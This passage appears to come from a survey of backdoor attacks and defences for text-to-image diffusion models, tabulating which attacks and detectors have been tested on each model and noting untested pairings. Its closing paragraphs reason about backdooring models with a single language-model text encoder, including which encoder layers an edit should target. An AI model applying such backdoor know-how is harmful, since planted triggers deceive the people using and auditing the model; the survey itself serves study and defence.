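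| Method | SD 1.4 or 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL | SD 3 or 3.5 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks on the text encoder** | | | | | |
| Rickrolling | yes | yes | yes | yes | |
| TWIST | yes | yes | yes | | yes, T5 only |
| MELT | yes | | yes | yes | |
| Sentence structure | yes | | | | |
| **Attacks on the denoiser** | | | | | |
| DreamBooth personalisation | yes | yes | yes | | |
| EvilEdit | yes | yes | yes | | |
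| SemBD | yes | | yes | | |
| BadBlocks | yes | yes | | | |
| VillanDiffusion | yes | | | | |
| LoRA across all layers | yes | | | | yes |
| **Defences** | | | | | |
| T2IShield | yes | | | | |
| DAA | yes | | | | |
| SET | yes | | | | |
| Textual perturbation | yes | | | | |
| UFID | yes | | | yes | |
| NaviT2I | yes | | | yes | |
| TNC-Detox | yes | | | | |

Several attacks work on SDXL, and two have worked on FLUX.1, but none of the defences discussed here has been tested on either model. UFID and NaviT2I have been tested on Stable Diffusion 3.5, but only against Rickrolling backdoors.

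Even on version 1.5, many combinations of attack and defence remain untested. Li and colleagues argue that T2IShield would miss TWIST because TWIST doesn't alter the attention layers, but they didn't run the detector. Their reason is weak, since Rickrolling also changes only the text encoder and T2IShield detects it well. TWIST may still evade T2IShield because it replaces only one object. EvilEdit and Textual Inversion do the same, and they don't cause the assimilation that T2IShield detects. Li and colleagues also expect TWIST to evade TERD and Elijah, but neither was suited to a trigger in the prompt.

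The table has no column for models that use a large language model as the text encoder, such as HiDream-I1, Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and Z-Image. Chen and colleagues mention HiDream-I1, but their experiments stop at Stable Diffusion 3. The closest evidence comes from T5, which was also trained on text alone. A rank-one edit to T5 worked in FLUX.1, and a small LoRA was enough to alter T5 in Stable Diffusion 3.

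The results for Stable Diffusion 3 suggest that FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and Z-Image could be easier targets in one respect, because each relies on a single encoder and no clean encoder would remain to offset an altered one. The edit's location would matter more in FLUX.2, which takes its text embedding from layers 10, 20 and 30 of Mistral. A change in an early layer could affect all three outputs, while a change in layer 25 could affect only the layer 30 output, and the other two would still encode the original prompt. An attacker who trained a LoRA across all the layers wouldn't have to find the right layer first.
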